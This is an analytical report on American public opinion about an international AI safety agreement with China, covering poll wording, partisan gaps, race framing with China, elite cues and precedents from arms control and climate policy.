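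Overall, 55% supported shared standards, 26% opposed them and 19% were not sure. Support was 55% among Democrats, 49% among Republicans and 60% among independents. The margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies about seven points for each party, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans could be due to chance. The gaps by education and gender were more than twice as wide. Support was 64% among college graduates and 49% among people without a degree, and 62% among men and 48% among women, who were also more often unsure.

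However, the question was mainly about allies. The supporters' argument described coordination with allies, and the opponents' argument warned that China would keep developing AI without restrictions. A voter could support shared standards among allies but oppose a treaty with China, or think that standards are pointless without China.

Fox News got a different result with a blunter question in a poll of about 1,000 registered voters on 15–18 May. The question did not mention safety standards and offered independence as the alternative to coordination. 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, and 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence.

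ARI's May survey of Republicans asked about a deal with China, but on terms very favourable to the United States. Respondents were told that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". These rules would stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that America set the global standard. Of the Republicans who answered, 47% strongly supported Trump negotiating such a deal, 30% somewhat supported it and 14% were not sure. The question named a president whom most of them liked, gave no argument against the deal, and did not mention anything the United States would give up. The results show that Republicans do not object to an AI agreement with China as such, but not whether they would accept limits that bound both countries.

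| What the question proposed | Date and sample | For | Against | No opinion | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on a treaty banning autonomous weapons | July–August 2025, 1,202 adults | 74% | 26% | 0% | 77% | 75% |
| Work with other countries on shared AI safety standards | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 55% | 26% | 19% | 55% | 49% |
| Coordinate with other countries on AI (or act independently) | May 2026, about 1,000 registered voters | 51% | 49% | 0% | about 60% | about 40% |
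| Trump to make China accept American AI rules | May 2026, 750 Republican voters | 77% | 9% | 14% | not asked | 77% |

Republican support thus ranges from about 40% to 77%, depending on what the agreement contains and who would negotiate it. None of these questions was about a mutual pause with China, which the seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to consider. Polls about pausing have mostly concerned AI development in general or American companies, and people might be more willing to support a pause if they knew China would pause too.

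### How wording changes the numbers

The AI Policy Institute's June poll also produced some of the highest figures in this debate. Among likely voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Democrats and Republicans differed by five points or less on these statements.

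Questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement tend to inflate support. Some people agree with almost any reasonable statement, particularly if they have not thought about the subject, because agreeing takes less effort than finding an objection. A statement can also include its own justification, as the one about Congress did by beginning with the claim that there was a serious risk of losing control. And it is easy to agree that an off switch should exist when the question leaves out what building one would involve.

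The same respondents were less supportive when they saw arguments for and against, with 71% supporting a bill requiring safety tests before release and 59% supporting government testing for national security risks. These are different policies, so the wording explains only part of the difference.

Two questions about a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's allow a cleaner comparison. The pollsters described the ban in almost the same words each time and changed only the alternative. 63% chose the ban over no regulation, including 56% of Republicans, while 21% chose it over mandatory safety measures for advanced models, including 18% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats. Most of those who chose the ban in the first question evidently wanted some regulation, and the ban was the only kind offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) fairly concludes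 from its questions that voters picked mandatory standards whenever these were an option.

Support for stopping AI development also varies between polls. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on development until safety is proven. When Quinnipiac offered several choices for what American AI companies should do, only 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. If the Senate's votes followed these opinions, an agreement on testing would have a much better chance of ratification than an agreement to halt development.

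People who answer "not sure" also affect the totals. If the undecided 19% in the AI Policy Institute's question on shared standards all turned against the idea, support would still lead by 55% to 45%, but Republicans would oppose it by 51% to 49%. If they split in the same way as everyone else, support would be 60% among Republicans and 68% overall. The overall figure would then be not far below the 74% who backed the weapons treaty in the Maryland survey, where almost everyone picked a side. Some of the difference between the two surveys therefore comes from how many people each recorded as undecided.

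Opinion on nuclear arms control follows a similar pattern. YouGov's *Policy Support* (2026) reports that 58% of 1,112 adult citizens surveyed on 15–18 May opposed letting the last US-Russian nuclear treaty lapse without a replacement, while 13% supported letting it lapse. The other 29% were not sure, even though the treaty had expired three months earlier. Among those with an opinion, about 82% were opposed, close to the eight in ten who favoured nuclear treaties in Kull's February survey. People with no opinion on an AI treaty would probably be the easiest for a campaign to win over, in either direction.

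### Salience and the November 2026 midterms

In mid-2026 few American voters considered AI a top issue, even among those who feared it most. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not name AI.

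Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Opinion could then move quickly, as it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Earlier polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans at the next election. A serious AI accident might similarly make an AI treaty matter to voters, although nobody can know which terms they would demand. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of voters thought AI would become a more important political issue and 15% thought it would become less important.

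Voters who care about AI also have no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own side was better equipped to handle AI. This helps a treaty in one way, because opposition to it has not become part of either party's identity. But a senator who votes against a treaty would have little to fear if voters do not expect the other party to do better.

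A late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters for Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) suggested that fears of such AI could influence the November elections. Ortutay and Sanders noted that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races.

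Most voters in the 2026 midterms named an issue other than AI as the most important one facing the country. In the AP Voter Poll, which questioned about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026), about four in ten named the economy and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) linked the election result to voters' exhaustion and exasperation with Trump.

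These figures don't rule out that AI influenced voters. A voter who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill, or feared losing a job to a chatbot, might have named the economy. But neither complaint is about losing control of advanced models, and an international safety agreement would do little about either. A senator could not conclude from the midterms that supporting an AI treaty would win votes or that opposing one would lose them.

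## How competition with China divides the parties on AI

Republican and Democratic voters gave similar answers on most domestic AI safeguards in 2026. They are most likely to differ over competition with China, where three claims often appear together but need different evidence. The first is that Republicans care more than Democrats about leading the world in AI. The second is that the parties diverge when people have to choose between national advantage and limits or cooperation. The third and strongest is that describing AI development as a race causes the parties to diverge. Polls can test the first two claims, but the third requires a randomised experiment.

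### How much each party values leading in AI

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June. Including people who lean towards each party, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. This 20-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

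Another 35% of Democrats said leading was somewhat important, and 29% said it was not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, those figures were 32% and 14%. In total, 69% of Democrats and 86% of Republicans thought leading was at least somewhat important. A president who seemed to be giving up the lead in an AI agreement would therefore have trouble in both parties, though more among Republicans.

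The share of Americans who consider US leadership in AI important depends heavily on which answers a pollster counts. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported that 79% of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Their figure comes from a 2025 Gallup survey made with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technological competition with China. In Pew's survey, 43% of adults called leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% of 2,000 adults rated American leadership at six or more on a scale from 0 to 10, including 37% who gave it a ten.

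Many people also rank leadership in AI below safety. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Labow reports that the parties gave similar answers on protecting workers and promoting innovation but differed on competing with other countries and limiting environmental harm.

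Republicans care more than Democrats about the United States leading in AI, but not because they are more afraid that it has already lost the lead. Pew also asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, and 36% of adults said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal and a third were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead, by 43% to 30%. A campaign warning that America is falling behind would therefore repeat what many Democrats already believe, and that belief has not made them care as much as Republicans do about leading.

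In RAND's analysis, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried than others about China becoming the leader. RAND concluded that this worry came from people's general view of China, not from fear of the technology. RAND did not test whether this holds within each party. If it does, the gap between the parties should depend on their views of China.

Age matters at least as much as party. 26% of adults under 30 told Pew that American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over.

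### When limits or cooperation might cost the lead

Survey respondents can say that leadership matters without giving up anything for it. A harder test is to make them choose between leadership and something else they want, as an AI agreement might.

The May poll by Fox News (2026) allows the cleanest comparison because it asked the same 1,002 registered voters about rules at home and about other countries, within the same few days. On rules at home, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation, a gap of six points. The gap was about 20 points on coordinating with other countries, which most Democrats favoured and most Republicans did not, while independents split evenly. Neither the sample nor the news can explain why the parties were further apart on coordination.

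It is less clear that competition with China explains the partisan gap. As Fox News describes the question, voters chose between coordinating and acting independently, and neither option mentioned China or losing a lead. The parties may be repeating an older disagreement about working with foreign governments. Gallup's results support that reading, since its survey asked only about friendly countries. It found that 58% of Democrats wanted to develop AI with a broad group of allies, compared with 30% of Republicans. But Gallup also offered the option of working with a smaller group of the closest allies, and only 19% of Republicans chose to develop AI independently. Many Republicans who prefer independence when given only two options would apparently accept partners they trust.

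*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a randomised survey in several countries, found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation of AI. Across the countries studied, people who favoured solving global problems together, even if their country had to give up some sovereignty, preferred international rules more strongly. But Republican doubts about such rules can change. After reading arguments on both sides, three-quarters of Republicans in the University of Maryland survey backed a treaty on AI weapons with UN inspections.

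The Politico poll of September 2026, which found Americans split on whether to slow down, raised the possibility of falling behind. According to Goddard, Trump's voters in particular gave priority to keeping the lead. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) breaks the results down by 2024 presidential vote. Kamala Harris's voters favoured pausing AI development over continuing to build powerful AI for its benefits by 58% to 28%. Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing.

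These figures do not show that concern about China produced the division. Harris's voters were also more likely to see at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, by 70% to 60%. In a poll of about 2,000 people, the difference between this 10-point gap and the 14-point gap on the pause could be due to chance. Harris's voters may favor a pause more because more of them fear AI.

Other pollsters have found majorities for caution even when they mentioned China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters conducted on 3–7 April. Most preferred stricter rules even if that meant losing the American lead to China. Republicans opposed regulation more than Democrats or independents did, but even with the lead at stake, more Republicans supported it than opposed it. Swartz gives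 no percentages by party, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Change Research had asked a similar question a year earlier, in March 2025. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% of voters wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation, while 20% wanted fewer rules. A majority of Republicans wanted strict rules. In the same survey, 65% thought it was worth trying to keep the lead over China. Many voters must have held both views, and they preferred the rules when the pollster made them choose. The 2026 description of Republicans is weaker than the 2025 one, since "more want it than oppose it" may fall short of a majority. But the 2026 question presented losing the lead to China as a consequence of regulation, which made it harder to favour rules.

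In the most lopsided result, from Fox News in December 2025, eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters favoured careful development to manage risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Majorities in every group compared chose caution, though Republicans, men and older voters were more likely than others to choose speed. TIME reported a closer match between the parties in 2024, when 75% of both Democrats and Republicans in an AI Policy Institute poll rejected racing ahead. In a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers, rules on AI were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, March 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

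Caution did well in these polls partly because of how the pollsters described it. In the December question, as Balara reports it, one option presented speed as a way to stay ahead of China, but the option favoring care did not warn that the United States might fall behind. A voter could choose care and assume that the United States would still win. Change Research ruled out that assumption and still found a majority for rules, while Politico found the public split over slowing down. The most likely reason for the difference is that people accept rules more easily than delay, as the polls on pausing development also suggest.

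| What respondents supported | Date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public interest over promoting innovation | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 55% | 49% | 6 |
| Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 2025, national sample of adults | 88% | 79% | 9 |
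| Export controls on AI software and hardware | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| Pausing AI development | September 2026, about 2,000 adults | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 |
| Coordinating with other countries over acting independently | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
| Developing AI with a broad group of allies | 2025, national sample of adults | 58% | 30% | 28 |

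Republicans and Democrats differ by less than ten percentage points on domestic rules and differ most on working with other countries. The question about shared standards is an exception, with a smaller gap than the others on cooperation, perhaps because its comparison with aviation and nuclear agreements reassured some Republicans.

None of these questions offered limits that would also bind China. Voters had to choose between American restraint and American speed, whereas an agreement would ask both countries to hold back. Including China could matter most to people who worry most about it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that conservatives were more concerned than liberals about China, and that some conservative men feared nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, though this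 was qualitative research on reactions to arguments and cannot show how common their view is. Gallup similarly found that support for the American military developing AI-enabled weapons depended on other countries developing them first.

Chinese negotiators might well ask for looser export controls on chips in return for limits on AI. Export controls had the widest party gap in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, with support from 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. Loosening them would be harder to justify to Republican voters, who already have more doubts about international cooperation.

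### How an experiment would test race framing

A poll cannot establish the causal claim in Goddard's headline, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Republicans who think of AI as a race may oppose an agreement for that reason, because they distrust China, or because they heard Trump speak against slowing down. A poll records these attitudes together and cannot separate their effects. Comparing polls from before and after a burst of race rhetoric does not help much, because other events in the same months could also change opinion.

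An experiment deals with the problem by randomly assigning who sees the frame. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats. Half of each group reads a neutral description of an AI agreement, and the other half reads the same description with an extra sentence about the need to beat China. Everyone then answers the same question. Because assignment is random, the two halves of each group should be alike in age, news habits, opinion of Trump and everything nobody thought to measure, so any difference in their answers must come from the extra sentence or from chance.

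The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented:

| Support for the agreement (invented) | Without race framing | With race framing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| Democrats | 70% | 68% | −2 |
| Gap between the parties | 10 | 23 | +13 |

The frame lowers support by 15 points among Republicans and by two among Democrats, so it widens the gap by 13. Testing whether the frame divides the parties requires measuring the change in this gap, because support could fall equally in both parties.

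If support had fallen by 10 points in both parties, race framing would not have widened the gap between them. It could still have prevented ratification, because overall support would have dropped from 65% to 55%, assuming parties of equal size, with 60% of Democrats and only 50% of Republicans in favour. Testing whether race framing divides the parties is therefore different from testing whether it hurts an agreement's chances.

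Such an experiment needs a large sample because it compares four groups, each with its own sampling error. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the 13-point widening would be about eight points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about five to 21. A study of this size could easily miss a real widening of five points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 5,600 people in total.

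### What experiments have found

No published experiment appears to report, by party, how framing AI development as a race affects support for an AI agreement, though several have tested parts of this question.

The closest study on AI is Zhang and Dafoe's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a national security official on the need to invest heavily and stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning about war but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even at the risk of a worse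 arms race, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

The article about staying ahead of China had little effect. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27%. Answers to the statements on investment and cooperation were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so most people did not treat the two as opposites.

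This is weak evidence against the idea that race framing moves opinion. Even the people who read no article had been told about an arms race, so the experiment compared arguments about a race, with no group free of race framing. This part of the paper includes no results by party. The experiment was also run before ChatGPT, when few respondents probably had firm opinions about AI, and before AI became a regular subject of summits.

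Experiments on the threat from China in general have used larger samples and reported results by party. In an early experiment in 2019, Myrick gave people an intelligence assessment of China from either nonpartisan experts or the Trump administration. Her results suggested that the Trump version widened the gap between the parties' foreign policy preferences, but Afiq bin Oslan reads them as showing no significant effect in either direction.

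Yeung and Xu repeated the test in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. One group read no warning, and the others read the same warning about China from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. All of them rated four policies on five-point scales, including higher military spending and limits on scientific exchange with China. The warnings raised support for tougher policies in both parties, whoever issued them. In 12 comparisons, the gap between the parties never widened by a statistically significant amount, and it narrowed significantly once. Biden's warning raised support for restricting scientific exchange by about a quarter of a point more among Democrats than among Republicans, who had favoured it more to begin with. Trump's warning may have widened the gap on military spending by a fifth of a point, but that could have been chance.

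*Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) surveyed 3,281 adults on whether they would give up some freedoms for national security. Everyone read a warning about China, randomly attributed to a Democratic-leaning, Republican-leaning or nonpartisan think tank, and rated six measures on seven-point scales. When the warning came from a nonpartisan source, Republicans were 0.64 points more favourable than Democrats to politicians who would ban certain social media platforms. When it came from a Democratic-leaning source, the difference shrank to about 0.2. Republicans were about 1.4 points more favourable to limiting immigration from unfriendly countries such as China, and the source of the warning made no difference. Because everyone read a warning, the study can measure the effect of its source but not of the warning itself.

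If people react to race framing on AI as they did to these warnings about China, the framing would make both parties warier of an agreement without driving them further apart. This is an inference from related subjects, and it depends on the parties starting from similar views. Yeung and Xu thought the warnings affected both parties similarly because both already saw China as a threat by 2023, more so than in 2019. People who agree that there is a threat can accept a warning from the other party, but the same warning might divide people who disagree about the threat.

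### How the parties see China

By 2026 the parties did disagree, at least about trade. In May, American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that is sceptical of free trade, asked 1,000 people whether the close economic relationship with China over the past 25 years had been good or bad for the United States. The net score (the share who said good minus the share who said bad) was +56 among Democrats, +9 among independents and −16 among Republicans.

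The 72-point gap in net scores overstates the divide, because a net score moves two points when 1% of respondents switch from "good" to "bad". If everyone had picked a side, +56 would mean that 78% of Democrats said good, and −16 would mean that 42% of Republicans did. That 36-point difference would still be wider than any of the party gaps on AI policy. American Compass found a similar divide when it asked whether China was a friend or a foe.

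YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), based on a week of interviews in the same month, found that 54% of 1,068 adult citizens called China unfriendly or an enemy, while 22% called it friendly or an ally. Even so, 35% wanted a closer relationship and only 15% a more distant one. But only 10% thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, compared with 39% for medical research. An agreement on incident reports or testing would require far less than sharing research, but its opponents could still describe it as sharing research.

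In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey, Americans in both parties distrusted China to regulate AI effectively. They differed over the US government, which 54% of Republicans trusted to do so, compared with 44% of all adults. A Republican who trusts the US government but not China has less reason to want an international agreement than a Democrat who has doubts about both. Inspections that did not rely on China's word would address the distrust of China that both share.

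It is harder to show that the parties are moving apart than that they differ, because pollsters have rarely repeated these questions in the same words. On AI, 75% of each party opposed racing ahead in 2024, while polls in 2026 found gaps between them. This suggests some widening, but different pollsters asked different questions. On China, the parties were far apart over trade in 2026, whereas Yeung and Xu described agreement in 2023, but Yeung and Xu had asked about security and American Compass asked about economics. On domestic AI rules, the Annenberg center did repeat its question, and the gap barely moved in the first half of 2026.

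Age may change these figures more slowly than party does, but more reliably. In the American Compass survey, the net score on economic ties with China was +65 in Generation Z, the youngest group, and −18 among the oldest. Younger adults also cared least about leading in AI. If they keep these views as they grow older, each election will bring in voters who are less receptive to descriptions of AI as a race with China. But older people vote at higher rates, and senators facing a treaty vote in the next few years would hear mostly from them.

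## Whether party leaders would change voters' minds

When pollsters asked about AI agreements in 2026, no president had campaigned for one and no opposition party had campaigned against one. If a president sent an agreement to the Senate, politicians would take sides and some voters would change their minds after hearing them. Political scientists call the signals from party leaders that voters use to form their views "elite cues."

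### How elite cues work

Most people would rather not spend the time it takes to judge a treaty. A Republican who hears that a Republican president supports one can support it too without reading it, because he assumes the president shares his values. A cue from a leader or expert can also include a reason, as when economists say that a tariff will raise prices, and people may accept the reason whoever gives it. Researchers disagree about how much of a cue's effect comes from the reason and how much from the party label.

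Lenz's work is the best evidence for the influence of the party label. Suppose a candidate proposes investing Social Security money in the stock market, and by election day people who like the idea are more likely to support him than before. The campaign may have made the issue matter more, so that people who already liked the idea moved to him, or his existing supporters may have adopted the idea from him. A single survey taken after the campaign couldn't distinguish between these explanations, so Lenz relied on panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once.

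*Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz 2009) re-examined four cases in which campaigns had seemed to make an issue matter more to voters, and concluded that supporters had instead adopted the candidate's view. Lenz's later book covers American elections from 1948 to 2008 and elections in Britain and the Netherlands.

Voters cannot follow a party leader's position if they do not know it. *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a press release from Lenz's university, says that fewer than half of voters correctly identified the parties' policies in two successive interviews. Lenz also found that some voters care deeply about policy but choose their candidate before the campaign starts. His evidence comes mostly from presidential campaigns, when voters hear far more about the candidates than they would about a treaty.

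### Which foreign policy issues respond to cues

Some foreign policy opinions change easily and others hardly at all. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) tested nine issues on the same sample of about 2,000 American adults in 2012, leaving out roughly 250 who did not lean towards either party. For each issue, one group read only a short description. Three other groups also read that experts held a certain view. One of these groups was told the experts were Democrats, another that they were Republicans, and the third was not told their party.

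Guisinger and Saunders expected the results to depend on how far the parties already disagreed and on how many people did not yet share the experts' view. Three of the issues show the pattern:

| Issue and experts' view | Agreed without a cue | After experts with no party | After Democratic experts | After Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not retaliate against China over its currency | Democrats 13%, Republicans 8% | Democrats +23, Republicans +16 | Democrats +16, Republicans +18 | Democrats +12, Republicans +20 |
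| Move naval forces to face China | Democrats 38%, Republicans 56% | Democrats +7, Republicans +9 | Democrats +9, Republicans no clear change | No clear change in either party |
| Limit emissions through cap and trade | Democrats 59%, Republicans 18% | No clear change in either party | No clear change in either party | Democrats −11, Republicans +11 |

On Chinese currency, few people in either party started out agreeing with the experts, and every version of the message persuaded both parties. Even the Democratic experts cut the share of Republicans who wanted tariffs by 24 points. On cap and trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits, the parties were already 41 points apart. Only the Republican experts changed opinion there, raising support among Republicans and lowering it by the same amount among Democrats, who had mostly favoured the policy already.

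Cues can also fail when voters in both parties agree. Most people in both parties opposed intervening in Syria, and the messages had small effects in 2012. The researchers repeated the test in August 2013, when American airstrikes seemed imminent, and found effects close to zero. They suspected that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had left people in both parties unwilling to support another war.

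Each group had fewer than 250 people from each party, so the experiments could have missed modest effects. The experts were also anonymous, nobody argued against them, and the researchers measured opinion immediately afterwards. A president who repeated a message for months might have more influence but would face organised opposition.

An AI agreement seems to fall near the middle of this range. In the 2026 polls on shared safety standards and on coordinating with other countries, the parties were six to about 20 points apart, and nearly half of voters were not in favour. Opinion on moving naval forces in 2012 was similar, although the pollsters worded their questions differently. If the same pattern held, independent experts could persuade some people in both parties, while politicians would mainly persuade their own side.

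*Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, published by Harvard's Epicenter, reported that Trump voters cared much less than others about what party elites in Washington thought. It also found that respondents moved towards whatever position they believed other respondents held. An endorsement from Republican senators might therefore persuade fewer of Trump's voters than evidence that other Republicans like the agreement.

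### Why a hawk can make peace at a lower price

An agreement with China would require Americans to accept restraint alongside a rival, and voters may judge it partly by who proposes it. Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, opened relations with communist China in 1972 and gained politically at home. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test whether a hawk (a politician known for favouring military strength) gains more at home from such an overture than a dove (one known for favouring diplomacy).

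Mattes and Weeks (2018) surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens in April and May 2017. Respondents read a story set in 2027, in which a fictional President Richards faced tense relations with China. The story randomly varied whether he was a hawk or a dove and whether he was a Democrat or a Republican. In half of the versions he withdrew troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and in the other half he changed nothing. Respondents said whether they approved of him, learned whether China had responded with friendship or taken advantage, and then rated him again.

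Withdrawing the troops raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and by 12 for a hawk, an advantage of 23 points for the hawk. When China took advantage of the withdrawal, respondents punished both presidents, but the dove more. When China responded with friendship, withdrawing made the hawk more popular than doing nothing would have, but it still made the dove less popular.

Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the difference. Voters were more confident that a peaceful gesture served the national interest when it came from a hawk, because hawks do not generally favor such gestures. They were also more likely to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate, while a dove who did the same gave them no new reason to think his judgment was balanced.

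The experiment measured approval of a fictional president who acted alone and whom no opposition party was attacking. An AI agreement would require commitments from China too, and the opposition might attack it, so the 35 and 12 points are not estimates of how many voters an AI treaty would lose. The comparison between hawks and doves is probably more reliable than either figure, since both kinds of president made the same gesture.

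Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, looked at senators and left voters out. They argued that a dove can also get an arms treaty ratified but has to pay more for it at home. They reached this conclusion with a mathematical model and four case studies. In the model, a politician's satisfaction with a level of military spending is:

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources that the politician's country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician values international influence compared with spending at home. A hawk has a high g. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries spend 0.25 and a treaty would cut both to 0.15. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 0.25.

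| Politician (invented numbers) | g | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Senator with the deciding vote | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Hawkish president | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

The senator wants the treaty only if the rival is likely to comply, but he knows less than the president about whether it will. A hawkish president would lose from a treaty that the rival broke, so the senator can take his signature as evidence that the rival will probably comply. A dovish president would rather cut spending even if the rival cheats, because his payoff is then 1.09 if he cuts and 1.07 if he doesn't. He might therefore sign a bad treaty as readily as a good one, so the senator learns nothing from his signature.

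A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who specialises in defence, whose endorsement other senators will trust. The president can secure that endorsement by promising more money for weapons the treaty does not cover. It is still informative even when everyone knows about the deal, because the specialist would demand more in return for endorsing an unsafe treaty.

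The four cases fit the argument. Jimmy Carter needed support from Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, for a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. Nunn and two colleagues asked for real increases in defence spending of at least 4 to 5%, rather than the 3% Carter had requested. Carter eventually offered about 4%, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances within weeks. Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons while seeking votes for New START. George W. Bush had made almost no concessions for a similar treaty in 2002, and Nixon had mostly agreed to spending he already wanted.

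Four treaties are too few to establish a general rule, and Obama's treaty differed from Bush's in ways other than the president's reputation. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and New START included new inspection terms for senators to examine. The cases do explain why polarization leads senators to demand more in return for their votes. In the model, a senator who benefits from denying the other party's president a success behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator.

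Voters might not notice the concessions a president makes to win senators' votes. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START, in which most people supported the treaty but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. An AI agreement might receive more attention because many people use AI, and that would make it harder for senators to bargain without voters noticing.

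Trump's reputation for confronting China over trade might help him make an agreement with it. Mattes and Weeks thought in 2018 that he could benefit in this way from talks with North Korea. But Kreps, Saunders and Schultz warned at the time, in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace*, that domestic politics had become more complicated than in Nixon's day. The advantage also depends more on reputation than on party, so a Democrat known for being tough on China might have it, while a Republican whom voters saw as eager for a deal might not.

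### How climate opinion divided by party

Climate change is the clearest example of how party leaders could divide public opinion on AI. In 1997 about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. By 2012 Democrats and Republicans were 41 points apart on cap and trade.

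In autumn 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and his colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that average opinion had hardly moved, but strong Democrats had shifted towards the administration's view and strong Republicans away from it. George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Cap and trade had begun as a Republican idea, and John McCain campaigned for it as the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, but nearly all House Republicans voted against a cap-and-trade bill in 2009.

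This sequence suggests that leaders moved first, though it does not prove it. In the 2012 experiment, Republican experts moved the two parties in opposite directions, which is further evidence that party labels affect opinion on climate policy. But voters also put pressure on politicians. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who proposed a carbon tax, lost his party's primary in 2010, which gave other Republicans reason for caution. Some people may also have changed party because of their views on the environment, which would widen the gap between the parties without anyone changing their mind about the climate.

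The parties are further apart on some AI questions, such as whether the technology is developing too fast, than they were on climate in 1997. But they remain close on domestic safeguards, so opinion on AI could still divide as climate opinion did.

The companies that would have to accept limits on AI are divided over them, whereas fossil fuel companies mostly resisted limits on emissions. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that some leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Rival political committees for and against regulation spent millions of dollars on the 2026 midterms. Republican politicians who favour limits can find allies and money in the industry, which few Republicans who favoured emissions cuts could do.

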